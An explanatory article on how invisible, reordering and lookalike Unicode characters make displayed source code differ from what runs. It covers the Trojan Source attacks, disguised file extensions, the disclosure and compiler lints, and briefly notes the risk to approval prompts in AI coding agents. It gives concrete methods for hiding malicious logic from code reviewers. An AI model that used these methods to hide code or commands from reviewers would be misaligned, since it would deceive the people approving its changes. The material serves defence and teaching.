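# Invisible and deceptive characters that make displayed code differ from executed code

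## How stored text becomes displayed text and running code

A computer stores text as numbers. Display software turns those numbers into shapes on a screen for people to read, while other software, such as the compiler that translates a program's source code into machine instructions, processes the numbers directly. The text on the screen normally matches what the other software processes. People rely on this when they inspect a proposed change to a program before accepting it, a practice called code review, and when they allow a command to run on their machine.

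Displayed text can differ from the code that runs because some characters are invisible, some look the same as others, and some change the order in which neighbouring characters appear. A person may then approve something other than what the machine runs. Criminals have used such characters to disguise email attachments since at least 2010. The risk to source code drew wide attention in 2021, when researchers at the University of Cambridge disclosed a set of attacks called Trojan Source. The same problem now affects AI coding agents, in which a language model edits files and asks a person to approve commands.

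### From bytes to glyphs, and from bytes to instructions

The Unicode Consortium (2026), which maintains the character standard on which nearly all modern software relies, gives a useful example in its rules for text that runs in two directions. A line of code adds two variables and compares the sum with 1. In Latin letters the line would be `x + tav == 1`, but the programmer has named the second variable in Hebrew, תו. The computer stores eleven characters:

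| Place in storage | Character | Code point | Bytes in UTF-8 | Place on screen, from the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | U+0078 | 78 | 1 |
| 2 | space | U+0020 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | + | U+002B | 2B | 3 |
| 4 | space | U+0020 | 20 | 4 |
| 5 | ת | U+05EA | D7 AA | 11 |
| 6 | ו | U+05D5 | D7 95 | 10 |
| 7 | space | U+0020 | 20 | 9 |
| 8 | = | U+003D | 3D | 8 |
| 9 | = | U+003D | 3D | 7 |
| 10 | space | U+0020 | 20 | 6 |
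| 11 | 1 | U+0031 | 31 | 5 |

A code point is the number that Unicode assigns to a character, written in base 16 after "U+". Files hold bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, so software needs a rule for writing code points as bytes. The most common rule, UTF-8, uses one byte for each basic Latin letter, digit and punctuation mark and two to four bytes for everything else, so the eleven characters above take up thirteen bytes. Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source*, the paper behind the 2021 disclosure, cites a survey in which 97% of the ten million most visited websites used UTF-8.

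To display the line, software decodes the bytes into code points, looks up the characters, applies any control characters, and draws a glyph, or visible shape, for each character from the chosen font. This whole process is called rendering. A compiler also starts by decoding bytes into code points, but it then groups them into names, operators and numbers and works out what the program should do. An interpreter, which runs source code directly, and a shell, which runs typed commands, work similarly. None of them uses a font, and Boucher and Anderson point out that they do not typically process the control characters that govern display order before parsing the code.

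Unicode assigns numbers to characters and leaves the glyphs to font makers. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure* chapter describes a font and its rendering software as an arbitrary mapping from characters to glyphs. The letters f and i may merge into a single glyph, and the same Arabic letter can take different shapes at the start, middle and end of a word. Letters from different scripts are separate characters even when they look identical. For example, the Latin, Cyrillic and Greek capital A have different code points but look the same in most fonts. Two programs may also draw the same plain text differently, which the standard treats as normal.

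Unicode has too many characters for anyone to recognize them all by sight. Version 17.0 contains 159,801, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 17.0 Release Announcement* (2025), and the Unicode Consortium (2026) planned for 172,848 in version 18.0 at its beta stage.

Language designers could keep most of these characters out of programs, and a stray control character among the names and operators usually causes a syntax error. But Boucher and Anderson found that most languages accept any characters, including control characters, in comments and strings. A comment is a note for human readers, which the compiler skips. A string is text that the program handles as data, such as a message to its user. Software for Egyptian customers needs Arabic in its strings, and its developers may well want Arabic in the comments too. Since the contents of comments and strings don't affect the program's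 grammar, a compiler has little reason to reject them.

An old edition of the JavaScript standard, Ecma International's *Source Text*, allows non-Latin characters in names. Carbon's *Unicode source files*, a proposal for a newer language, proposes defining a program as a sequence of Unicode code points. Restricting names to English letters would not solve the problem. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), a technical standard for language designers and toolmakers, notes that most of the issues it covers arise even when characters outside ASCII, the 128-character set for English, appear only in strings and comments.

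### Stored order and displayed order

Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, but numbers and English words inside them run from left to right. Unicode stores all text in logical order, which is roughly the order in which a person reads or types it. The order on the screen is obvious when text runs in only one direction, but not when directions mix. For example, a full stop after a Hebrew word at the end of an English sentence could go to the left or right of that word. If each program handled such cases in its own way, the same message would look different in different programs, and some versions would be unreadable.

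The Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm determines a single display order for text that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left scripts. It assigns every character a directional type. Letters are "strong" and have a fixed direction, most digits are "weak", and spaces and much punctuation are "neutral" and depend on the surrounding characters. The algorithm uses these types to give each character a level, even for left-to-right and odd for right-to-left, and then reverses the runs with the higher levels. The Unicode Consortium illustrates this with capitals in place of right-to-left letters. In the stored sentence "car means CAR.", the three capitals get level 1 and the rest gets level 0, so the screen shows "car means RAC." A Hebrew reader reads the last word from right to left and gets the intended word.

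This works well for prose. In the line of code, however, the equals signs are neutral and the digit is weak, so everything from the Hebrew name to the end of the line becomes one right-to-left run. The screen shows x, a plus sign, 1, two equals signs and the Hebrew name. A person reads this as a test of whether x plus 1 equals tav, but the compiler tests whether x plus tav equals 1. If x is 3 and tav is 4, the program's test fails even though the displayed test would succeed.

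This line involves no attack and no hidden characters. The algorithm worked as intended and affects only display; under the specification, software should still interpret the characters in logical order. Unicode also provides invisible bidirectional control characters, which change the display order where the automatic order would be hard to read. One of them, the right-to-left override, forces the characters after it to run from right to left. It is intended for limited uses, such as part numbers that mix Hebrew letters, English letters and digits, and the specification advises avoiding overrides wherever possible because of security concerns.

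### Disguised file extensions

The earliest reports of abuse concern file names. Windows uses the extension, the letters after the last dot, to decide how to open a file. For example, .exe marks a program and .doc marks a Word document. An attacker puts a right-to-left override, U+202E, shortly before the end of a program's name, and the rest of the name appears in reverse. MITRE's *Masquerading* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes a Windows screensaver, a kind of program, disguised this way. Its stored name has "xcod.scr" after the override, which appears on the screen as "rcs.docx".

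KrebsOnSecurity (2011), the blog of the journalist Brian Krebs, described a wave of spam that used the trick to disguise Bredolab malware as a company invoice. The displayed file name ended in "exe.doc". Krebs gives the stored ending as "doc.exe", but only "cod.exe" reads as "exe.doc" in reverse. Commtouch, a security company, said that outbreaks of malware spam had increased from one every ten to fourteen days in 2010 to as many as three a day. Krebs wrote that the threat was not new. The Georgia Straight, a Vancouver newspaper, found that specialists knew of the danger by 2006, and the first reported malware case it could find was from 2010.

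Krebs also renamed a copy of the Windows command prompt so that it appeared as "evilexe.doc" and tried to attach it to a Gmail message. Gmail refused the file as an executable, so its filter evidently had not relied on the displayed name. But the warning message repeated the file name with its override character, which made part of the warning display backwards.

The same text could also look different in different windows on one computer. *edocinU edirrevO tfeL ot thgiR gnisU erawlaM* (Sean, 2011), a post on the blog of the security company F-Secure, describes a sample that Windows listed as an .exe application inside a zip archive but that appeared to be a .doc file after extraction. According to MITRE, the graphical tool for the Windows registry, the system's database of settings, displays the characters reversed, while the command-line tool by default does not. The trick was still in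 use more than a decade later, when a reader of KrebsOnSecurity (2023) received a tax form that looked like a PDF and noticed, when he tried to rename it, that the right arrow key moved his cursor to the left.

A mail filter can detect the technique by checking the stored name, as Gmail's refusal suggests. MITRE considers the technique hard to prevent because it abuses a normal feature of the system, but that seems too pessimistic for mail services. Filtering was difficult in 2011 because spammers sent their files in zip archives, which many mail programs could not reliably look inside.

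### Five ways for the screen and the program to differ

With source code, the person at risk is a reviewer rather than the recipient of an email. The Unicode Consortium describes the basic problem as two different lines of code in memory that look the same, or confusingly similar, on the screen. More precisely, suppose a person sees a stored string *s* on the screen and infers from its appearance that the string is *t*. There is a problem if running *s* and running *t* have different effects.

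Sometimes the program contains both strings, as when two functions have names that look alike and the reader takes them for one function. In other cases only *s* exists and *t* is the reader's misreading of it, as with the Hebrew variable above. The definition does not require an attacker. A programmer who types part of a name with the wrong keyboard layout can cause the same confusion by accident and then be unable to find the error.

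The means of producing a mismatch fall into five kinds, and each defeats a different assumption about the screen.

| Kind | What happens | What the person has assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Right-to-left letters or bidirectional control characters make text appear in an order other than the stored one. | The machine takes the characters in the order shown. |
| Lookalikes | A confusable, such as a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one, makes two different names look the same. | Names that look the same are the same. |
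| Invisible characters | A character that draws nothing, such as a zero-width space, changes a string without changing its appearance. | Everything in the text is visible. |
| Terminal control codes | A terminal, the program that displays command-line text, obeys an escape sequence in the text instead of displaying it, and so hides or overwrites other text. | The terminal only displays the text. |
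| Replacement or conversion after viewing | A web page puts a different command on the clipboard, or software converts a string to another standard form after someone has checked it. | The string that runs is the string on the screen. |

A program can scan a file for reordering controls, lookalikes and invisible characters because they are all in the stored text. Boucher and Anderson report that bidirectional control characters also survive copying and pasting in most browsers, editors and operating systems. But if a web page replaces a command on its way to the clipboard, both the displayed command and the pasted one may consist of ordinary English letters, in which case searching either for strange characters will find nothing.

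Code review depends on these assumptions more than reviewers usually notice. Boucher and Anderson call human review the principal control against malicious changes to source code. They recall an attempt to plant a backdoor in the Unix kernel, the core of the operating system, by changing a double equals sign, which compares two values, to a single one, which overwrites a value. The attempt failed because experienced developers saw the change. Had the screen still shown two equals signs, their experience would have been of little use, and rereading the line would not have helped. A hidden change can still leave signs, such as odd colouring in the editor or a cursor that jumps about in the line, but Boucher and Anderson doubt that most developers would notice these in a long review.

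A person who approves a command makes the same assumptions but has fewer ways to catch a mistake. A code reviewer can usually read the surrounding code, and tests or colleagues may catch a mistake before the software ships. An approval prompt, the message in which a coding agent shows a pending action and asks for permission, may contain only a single line of text, and the command runs once the person agrees.

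## Trojan Source and reordered code

Boucher and Anderson showed that the same kind of control character used to disguise file types in 2011 can also hide a change in what a program does. In their attack, the screen shows a valid, harmless line of code, while the compiler translates another valid line made of the same characters in a different order. They got the idea from their earlier work on machine learning, in which they used direction controls and lookalike letters to defeat toxic-content filters and translation systems. They published the attack on 1 November 2021 and presented the full paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2023.

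### The direction controls

The attack uses nine invisible characters. Each one either opens a stretch of text with its own direction or closes such a stretch.

| Kind | Characters | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Left-to-right embedding (LRE, U+202A), right-to-left embedding (RLE, U+202B) | Sets the overall direction of the text that follows, though letters keep their own direction. |
| Override | Left-to-right override (LRO, U+202D), right-to-left override (RLO, U+202E) | Forces every following character, letters included, to run in one direction. |
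| End of an embedding or override | Pop directional formatting (PDF, U+202C) | Closes the most recent open embedding or override. |
| Isolate | Left-to-right isolate (LRI, U+2066), right-to-left isolate (RLI, U+2067), first strong isolate (FSI, U+2068) | Sets the overall direction and separates the text from its surroundings. FSI takes its direction from the first letter with a fixed direction. |
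| End of an isolate | Pop directional isolate (PDI, U+2069) | Closes the most recent open isolate and anything still open inside it. |

Embeddings can change the order of the text around them, and Unicode 6.3 introduced isolates to prevent this. The Unicode Consortium (2025) gives the example of an English sentence that contains a right-to-left book title followed by a price. If an embedding surrounds the title, the price moves to the other side of it, because a number that follows right-to-left text joins the order of that text. An isolate keeps the price in place. Unicode's ordering rules treat the whole isolate as a single neutral character within the surrounding text, so nothing inside it can affect the order outside. The Consortium now recommends isolates over embeddings for new documents.

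All these characters stop taking effect at the end of the paragraph, which in source code is normally the end of the line. An attacker can therefore rearrange text within a line but cannot move it to another line.

Unicode also has three direction marks, which are invisible but otherwise behave exactly like a single left-to-right or right-to-left letter. Boucher and Anderson leave them out of their list, but a right-to-left mark could still change the displayed order of digits and operators, as the Hebrew variable name did in `x + תו == 1`.

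### How two words change places

Suppose a file contains the text "abc def" with six controls in it. A right-to-left isolate surrounds the whole text, and a left-to-right isolate surrounds each of the two words. The bidirectional algorithm gives the characters these levels:

| Stored text | RLI | LRI | abc | PDI | space | LRI | def | PDI | PDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

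The line starts at level 0, the normal level for left-to-right text. A right-to-left isolate raises its contents to the next odd level, here 1. A left-to-right isolate inside it raises its contents, the letters "abc", to the next even level, 2. The PDI after "abc" returns the level to 1, so the space is at level 1. Another left-to-right isolate then raises the second word to level 2.

The algorithm then works down from the highest level to the lowest odd level. At each level, it reverses every unbroken run of characters at that level or above.

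| Step | Text, with the invisible controls left out |
|---|---|
| Stored order | abc def |
| Reverse each run at level 2 | cba fed |
| Reverse the run at level 1 and above | def abc |

Two reversals restore the order of the letters in each word, but the second also swaps the words. The screen shows "def abc", while the file still contains "abc def".

The reordering depends on the inner isolates. Latin letters stay left-to-right inside a right-to-left isolate, and a space between two Latin letters takes the same direction. Without the inner isolates, the whole phrase would rise to level 2 as one run, and the two reversals would restore the original order. Because each word has its own isolate, the bidirectional algorithm treats it as a separate neutral object in right-to-left text and places the first word on the right and the second on the left.

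Boucher and Anderson also give a simpler example, in which one right-to-left isolate around "abc" produces "cba". This seems to be a mistake, because under the Consortium's rules the three letters go up to level 2 and read normally, as the Latin word "car" does inside a right-to-left isolate in one of the specification's own examples. Only an override would reverse the letters. The error does not affect the attack, which depends on moving whole pieces of code while keeping each of them readable. An attacker can put the pieces of a line in almost any order by nesting more isolates.

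### From a shuffled line to a different program

Boucher and Anderson put the controls in comments and strings, where most compilers accept them. Controls in a comment are useful to an attacker mainly because they can also change how code outside the comment is displayed. The bidirectional algorithm ignores a program's grammar, so if a comment contains a control that opens a stretch of right-to-left text and nothing closes that stretch, the control affects the display past the comment to the end of the line. The compiler skips the control along with the rest of the comment, but the comment's end marker and the code beside it appear in a different place on screen.

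Boucher and Anderson say their key insight is that the displayed order can also be valid code, whereas a random rearrangement would look wrong to any reviewer. They describe three ways to use valid reorderings, which they call commenting-out, early return and stretched strings.

Commenting-out makes part of a comment look like code. In C, a comment starts with `/*` and ends with `*/`. The Trojan Source website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, shows a short C program that should print a message only for administrators.

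| Line on the screen | What the compiler processes |
|---|---|
| `bool isAdmin = false;` | The same line: the user is not an administrator. |
| `/* begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {` | `/* if (isAdmin) { begin admins only */`, which is entirely a comment |
| `printf("You are an admin.\n");` | The same line, with no condition attached |
| `/* end admins only */ }` | A comment that contains the closing brace |

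A reviewer sees a short comment followed by a test, and expects the program to print nothing because `isAdmin` is false. In the stored file, the test comes before the comment's end marker, so the compiler discards it as part of the comment and the program always prints "You are an admin." The closing brace on the last line must also be inside a comment, like the opening brace on the second line, because an unmatched closing brace would cause a syntax error.

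Display software mirrors braces and brackets in right-to-left text so that an opening bracket still opens towards the text it encloses. A stored `{` can therefore appear as `}`. Boucher and Anderson consider mirroring especially treacherous for `<` and `>`, because it can make "less than" look like "greater than".

The early return does the opposite by making real code look like part of a comment. A return statement ends a function, so the program skips the rest of it. In Boucher and Anderson's Python example, a function appears to take 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100. Its description, which Python programmers write as a string at the start of the function, appears to contain the word "return". In the stored file, the string ends before that word, so Python executes the word as a statement. The function stops before the subtraction, and Alice still has 100.

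In a stretched string, text that appears to be outside a string is actually inside it. For example, the displayed code compares a user's access level with the string "user", and a comment follows. The apparent comment is part of the string, so the program compares "user" with a longer string and the two do not match. If the program grants administrator rights to anyone whose level is not "user", an ordinary user gets them. Boucher and Anderson acknowledge that an attacker could make the comparison fail with less effort, and without reordering, by putting a zero-width space or a lookalike letter in the string.

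### Tests on languages and editors

Boucher and Anderson wrote small demonstration programs in twelve languages: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, assembly language and Solidity. The displayed code of each program seemed to print nothing, but the program printed "You are an admin." when run. In Python and SQL, all three techniques worked in ordinary-looking code. In each of the other ten languages, one technique worked only in code with an unusual style, which an attentive reviewer might question. In C, for example, the comment end marker `*/` is displayed as `/*` when reversed, so an early return requires an odd-looking marker that reads the same both ways.

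In the experiments, C# allowed direction controls even in variable names and ignored them, so a name with a control and the same name without it referred to the same variable. Rust's compiler warned about an unused variable in the commenting-out example, though an attacker could easily avoid the warning. Boucher and Anderson got the same results when they stored the programs in a Chinese and an Israeli text encoding instead of UTF-8, so the weakness does not depend on UTF-8.

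Solidity, a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain, was the only one whose compiler had a defence before the disclosure. The compiler rejected embeddings and overrides but accepted isolates. Since isolates alone are enough to swap two words, as with "abc def" above, the defence did not stop the attack.

In October 2021 Boucher and Anderson opened their examples in ten code editors, testing each on whichever of Windows 10, macOS and Ubuntu it was available for. Visual Studio Code and Atom displayed the deceptive version on all three systems, and Eclipse and Emacs did so on two. Xcode displayed it on macOS. Sublime Text ignored the controls, while Notepad++ and IntelliJ drew them as visible symbols. Vim showed their code points on macOS and Ubuntu but garbled the line on Windows. GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab, where developers store and review code, displayed the deceptive version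 in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. In Safari all three sites put the text in the wrong order, which would have made the deception noticeable.

Two reviewers using different editors could therefore see different programs in the same file. The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021) notes that the danger is greatest when everyone on a team uses tools that apply the controls. A single colleague using Vim might have uncovered the attack. All three websites and several editors have since added warnings or visible symbols.

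### Searches for real attacks

The idea of reordering code was older than the Trojan Source paper. Russ Cox's *On “Trojan Source” Attacks* (2021) lists earlier public examples for Go in 2017, Rust in 2018, C++ in 2019 and Ruby in 2020. Boucher and Anderson found the Go report only after publishing their paper, and it had not led to a fix. So attackers may already have used the technique.

Boucher and Anderson wrote a search pattern for comments and strings that end with a direction control still open. GitHub ran it on all the source code, apart from markup languages, in the public commits (recorded sets of changes to a project) that it had received from January to mid-October 2021. Out of more than 1 billion commits, 7,444 matched, and these led to 2,096 different files that were still public in October.

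Boucher and Anderson classed 98.8% of the matches as false positives. Some files had a left-to-right embedding character at the start of a file path, and others had malformed strings in right-to-left languages. They suspect most matches came from programming tools that insert a control character to force a text direction and never close it.

The other 1.2%, which would be about 25 files if the percentage refers to files, used techniques similar to Trojan Source:

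- Slither, a tool that checks Solidity programs for security flaws, searches for right-to-left overrides. Its authors had included an example in which an override swaps two one-letter variables.
- Several JavaScript programs used direction controls to make their code harder to read. Boucher and Anderson point out that this is not necessarily malicious.
- Some programs generated disguised file extensions of the kind that spammers used in 2011.
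- Two matches came from organisations that had received the confidential report on Trojan Source and were trying out the attack in public before the agreed date.

None of these was a demonstrated attack on someone else's software. But the search covered only public code and less than ten months of changes, and it looked only for unterminated controls. It would have missed the "abc def" example, which displays "def abc" while the program uses "abc def", because all six of its controls are properly closed.

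The Rust project ran a search that avoids some of these limits. It searched every version of every package published on crates.io, the public library of Rust code, up to 17 October 2021 for any use of the nine controls, closed or not. Only five packages contained them, and none of the uses was malicious. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, likewise reported at the time of the disclosure that there was no evidence of real attacks. But both searches ended before the paper came out, so they do not cover the period in which any attacker could read how to carry out the attack.

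### The disclosure

Before publishing, Boucher and Anderson confidentially alerted nineteen companies and organisations that made affected software. They sent the first reports on 25 July 2021 and set a 99-day embargo to allow time for fixes. All nineteen confirmed receipt, and nine eventually promised a patch. Eleven ran programmes that reward reports of security flaws, and five of these paid, on average, $2,246.40.

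The reports met with resistance partly because the flaw was unfamiliar. Boucher and Anderson found that recipients tended to close a report at once if it did not match a well-known, easily demonstrated type of vulnerability. Reports that named a specific product at risk worked best. A formal identifier also helps to get a report read, but the maker of the affected product normally requests one, and no single maker was responsible for this flaw. MITRE, the issuer of last resort for the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, assigned two identifiers on 18 October and attached both to the Unicode specification. CVE-2021-42574 covers reordering, and CVE-2021-42694 covers lookalike letters in names.

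CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, accepted the case on 9 September. It brought in three more suppliers and gave those involved a private forum, which thirteen of the recipients used. On the day MITRE issued the identifiers, Boucher and Anderson wrote to a mailing list for the security teams of 21 operating systems. They consider such teams valuable because companies that sell Linux have the money and the motive to get shared open-source tools fixed.

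### Whether compilers should reject the controls

Compiler makers disagreed about whether this was their responsibility. The table gives their responses as Boucher and Anderson reported them in 2023, when no language specification had yet changed.

| Project | Response | What happens when someone compiles affected code |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | Two checks in the compiler, rustc, from version 1.56.1 | An error, by default, for any of the nine controls in a string or comment |
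| GCC, a widely used compiler for C and C++ | A warning option called `-Wbidi-chars` | A warning, by default, about unterminated controls |
| LLVM, the project behind the Clang compiler | Checks in clang-tidy, a separate tool | Nothing, unless the developer also runs clang-tidy |
| Java | None; its developers regard the matter as one for code editors | Nothing |

Rust responded most strictly, although its security team did not consider the issue a flaw in the compiler. A programmer who needs a direction control in a string can write a visible code for it, such as `\u{202E}`, and the error message suggests the right one. An error message that quotes the offending line could itself appear in the wrong order, as Gmail's warning did in 2011, so rustc always replaces the controls in its output. Wilk (2021), in *Re: CVE-2021-42574*, quotes part of this change. According to a comment in the code,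 command-line programs do not support the controls consistently.

GCC's developers tracked their work in *Bug 103026*. The patch that added the option, *libcpp: Implement -Wbidi-chars*, defined three settings. The default, `unpaired`, warns about direction controls that are not properly closed, `any` warns about every direction control, and `none` turns the check off. At first the option also warned about controls written as visible codes. *Bug 104030* called this overzealous, since editors do not turn such codes into real controls and the codes are unlikely to mislead anyone. The developers then made that part of the check optional.

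Rustc rejects bidirectional controls even when they are terminated, while GCC's default allows terminated ones. Boucher and Anderson suggest that banning only unterminated controls may be better than banning them all, because people who write comments in Hebrew or Arabic may have good reasons to use the controls. Controls terminated inside their own comment or string can't rearrange the code outside it, but they can still rearrange the contents of a string, so a reviewer could misread a file path or a command that the program will use.

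LLVM's developers kept the check out of the compiler for speed, while others objected on principle. Gathman (2021), in *Re: Trojan Source Attacks*, agreed with another contributor to a security mailing list that displaying Unicode is a matter for the user interface, and that calling compilers "impacted" misunderstands the issue. On this view, it is better to look for the controls with a separate lint, an automatic check for suspicious source code. The contributor added that a check that amounted to banning everything except ASCII would be a step backwards.

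Cox made the most detailed case against changing compilers. He argued that a compiler is only one of many programs that process text files with comments or strings, and that fixing them all would be an endless task. As far as he could tell, Rust's new errors did not apply to `Cargo.toml`, which tells Rust's build tool which packages to use, and he named nine similar files for other tools. He thought it made more sense for code review tools and editors to show suspicious characters, because a project usually has one review tool and a few common editors. He also doubted that the attack added much to the existing danger, because someone who can submit arbitrary changes can find subtler and more deniable ways to hide a flaw, and many projects that accept changes from strangers do not read them closely anyway. In the event-stream incident, attackers hid malicious code in a compressed JavaScript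 file, and the developers of Copay, the affected product, missed it when they updated their dependencies.

Boucher and Anderson accept that reordering is strictly a matter for the language, not the compiler. But they point out that most C compilers already warn about `gets`, a notoriously unsafe standard function, and they see no reason to treat direction controls differently. A check in the compiler protects everyone who uses that compiler, including people who have never heard of the attack. Boucher and Anderson want the check on by default, with an option to turn it off.

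Cox is right that a check in the compiler leaves build files exposed. Those files need another safeguard, such as an automatic search of the whole project before each build. But his remarks about careless review are also a reason not to rely on review tools alone. A warning on a review page helps only if someone opens the page, whereas a compiler processes every source file that goes into the program, including dependencies that nobody has read. The check also seems to affect little existing code. GitHub's search matched about seven in every million commits, and Rust's search found five packages in the history of crates.io. Programmers can replace the few legitimate uses of these characters in strings with visible codes.

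Debian's *CVE-2021-42574*, an entry in the Linux distribution's security tracker, lists rustc 1.48.0 in the bullseye release as vulnerable and the versions in later releases as fixed. Debian rates the problem's urgency as "unimportant". According to the same entry, the Unicode specification lets software adapt the bidirectional algorithm to program text. The Unicode Consortium has since set out this different remedy in its standard for source code.

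## Lookalike letters in names and the compilers that warn about them

A C function in the Unicode Consortium's standard for source code appears to set every number in a matrix to zero. With new names for everything except the two loop variables, the code is:

```c
void clear(double** grid, int height, int width) {
  for (int i = 0; i < height; ++i) {
    double* cells = grid[i];
    for (int і = 0; і < width; ++і) {
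      cells[i] = 0.0;
    }
  }
}
```

The outer loop goes through the rows, and the inner loop should go through the columns of each row. C lets an inner loop reuse the name of an outer variable, so a reader takes the `i` in `cells[i]` to be the column number. But the variable on the fourth line is the Cyrillic letter і, U+0456, while the variable everywhere else is the Latin letter i, U+0069. The compiler therefore creates two variables. The inner loop changes only the Cyrillic one, and `cells[i]` uses the Latin one, which holds the row number. With three rows and three columns, the function does this:

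| Latin i | Cyrillic і | What a reader expects | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 | Clears all of row 0 | Clears column 0 of row 0 three times |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | Clears all of row 1 | Clears column 1 of row 1 three times |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | Clears all of row 2 | Clears column 2 of row 2 three times |

Only the diagonal of the matrix is set to zero. If the matrix has more rows than columns, the function also writes past the end of the later rows, which can corrupt other data. The code contains no direction controls, so the checks that compiler makers added after Trojan Source would not detect the problem.

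### From web addresses to function names

Lookalikes first became a security problem in web addresses. Boucher and Anderson describe a July 2000 campaign in which someone registered paypaI.com, with a capital I in place of the lowercase l, to collect PayPal passwords. Both letters are plain ASCII. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher published the article *The Homograph Attack* in February 2002. The problem grew when domain names began to accept other scripts, which contain many more lookalikes.

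Boucher and Anderson tested lookalike letters in source code by writing programs with two functions whose names both looked like `sayHello`. One name had a Latin H and the other a Cyrillic Н. The trick worked in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL and Bash, and failed only in assembly language and Solidity. The C++ program, compiled with Clang, printed "Goodbye, World!" MITRE's identifier for this weakness is CVE-2021-42694.

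An attacker could do more harm by imitating a common function. Boucher and Anderson give the example of a false `hashPassword`, perhaps in an imported library, that returns the correct result but first sends the unprotected password over the network. Most editors displayed the Cyrillic letter like any other, including Notepad++ and IntelliJ, which did draw direction controls as visible symbols.

Only rustc and GCC produced a warning or error in the test. Rustc warned about the Cyrillic letter but still compiled the program. GCC stopped with an error about a stray token, though this was probably not a defence against lookalikes. Boucher and Anderson list their GCC version as 7.6.0, and according to Urban's *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39 v2* (2022), GCC did not accept such letters in names until version 10. The older version would therefore also have rejected a harmless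 variable name written in Russian.

### Comparing names by their skeletons

*Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Hadley and Pournader, 2026) sets out the usual method for a compiler to calculate whether two names look alike. The method reduces each name to a "skeleton", and two names are confusable if they have the same skeleton.

The method relies on a data file that maps characters to prototypes, which are one or more characters that stand for a shape. For example, the Cyrillic с maps to the Latin c, and œ maps to the letters o and e. A character without an entry is its own prototype.

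Suppose a program contains the name `clé`, French for "key", and an imitation of it. The imitation replaces the c with a Cyrillic с and the l with the digit 1, and it has an invisible character, the zero-width joiner, before the é.

| Step | Real name | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Stored characters | c, l, é | Cyrillic с, 1, joiner, é |
| 1. Split accented letters into letter and accent | c, l, e, acute accent | Cyrillic с, 1, joiner, e, acute accent |
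| 2. Remove characters that normally draw nothing | c, l, e, acute accent | Cyrillic с, 1, e, acute accent |
| 3. Replace each character with its prototype | c, l, e, acute accent | c, l, e, acute accent |
| 4. Split accented letters again, in case step 3 produced any | c, l, e, acute accent | c, l, e, acute accent |

The skeletons match, so the names are confusable. A skeleton is only for comparison. It may mix scripts, and it can change when Unicode updates the data, so a program that stores skeletons has to recalculate them after each update.

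The method gives false alarms, partly because resemblance depends on the font. The data come from a search of many fonts for characters with identical glyphs and from further lists collected from volunteers. They exclude a pair only if its two characters always looked different at common sizes, both within and across fonts. The capital I and the small l therefore count as lookalikes, although fonts for programmers often distinguish them. The Unicode Consortium suggests that an editor could use data specific to its font when that font is known.

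Even ordinary English words can collide. The letters "rn" look much like an m, and if the data map m to "rn", "modem" and "modern" both become "rnodern". paultendo's *Confusable detection without NFKC* describes a project that removed this mapping from its version of the algorithm to reduce false positives.

The method also raises false alarms because it treats resemblance as transitive: if A looks like B and B looks like C, then A and C get the same skeleton, even if nobody would confuse them. Hadley and Pournader accept this because a more exact measure of closeness would need more computation and more sophisticated data.

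The method can also miss lookalikes because its data cover pairs in which a single character resembles another character or a sequence, but not pairs of sequences. In Tamil, for example, the word "shri" can start with either of two letters that normally look quite different, but the two spellings look identical on some common platforms.

### Names with right-to-left letters

Two names can also look alike because the screen reorders their characters. In a left-to-right line, a digit stored after a Hebrew letter appears to the left of it. A name stored as the letter a, the Hebrew letter alef and the digit 1 therefore looks the same as one stored as a, 1, alef. The steps above would give the two names different skeletons because they compare the characters in stored order.

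Hadley and Pournader's bidirectional skeleton solves this by using the displayed order. The software first arranges the characters as they would appear in a line of a given direction, puts accents and vowel points back after their letters, and replaces mirrored brackets and comparison signs with the ones that appear on screen. Then it calculates the skeleton as before. Both example names become a, l, alef, since the digit 1 has the prototype l.

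Whether the two names look alike depends on the direction of the line. In a right-to-left line, the first appears from left to right as 1, alef, a, and the second as alef, a, 1, so they are easy to tell apart. The extra work is small for most programs, because in a left-to-right line a name without right-to-left letters has the same skeleton with or without reordering, and the software can skip that step.

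### What the Rust compiler checks

The source file *non_ascii_idents.rs* in the Rust compiler, rustc, defines four lints for names that contain non-ASCII characters. A crate is the unit that Rust compiles at one time, usually a library or a program.

| Lint | Default | What triggers it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `non_ascii_idents` | Off | Any name with a character outside ASCII | Lookalikes made of ASCII characters |
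| `uncommon_codepoints` | Warning | A name with a character outside Unicode's list of those suitable for secure names | Everyday Cyrillic and Greek letters, which are on the list |
| `confusable_idents` | Warning | Two different names in the same crate with the same skeleton, at least one of them not plain ASCII | Pairs of ASCII names, and a lookalike whose original does not occur in the crate |
| `mixed_script_confusables` | Warning | A crate whose names use another script, but only letters that resemble those of a different script | A lookalike in a crate that also uses a distinctive letter of the same script |

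Rust's developers designed the `confusable_idents` lint to run only if a crate contains a non-ASCII name, and never to report two ASCII names as a pair. This prevents false alarms about `modem` and `modern`, but the lint would also miss `paypal` and `paypaI` (with a capital I). It would catch a Rust version of the matrix example, because the Cyrillic і and the Latin i occur in the same crate. The compiler also compares names with Rust's keywords in the same way.

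The `mixed_script_confusables` lint caught `sayHello`. It does not need two names to compare, because it checks whether a crate really uses a script. A crate written partly in Russian will normally contain letters such as ж, which look like no Latin letter. If the only Cyrillic letters are ones like о and р, they are more likely to be imitations. In a Rust test file, *lint-mixed-script-confusables.stderr*, the compiler flags a type name that starts with a Greek capital alpha and a module called `роре` in Cyrillic letters. The message gives the code point of each suspicious letter, so the programmer can identify it without relying on its shape.

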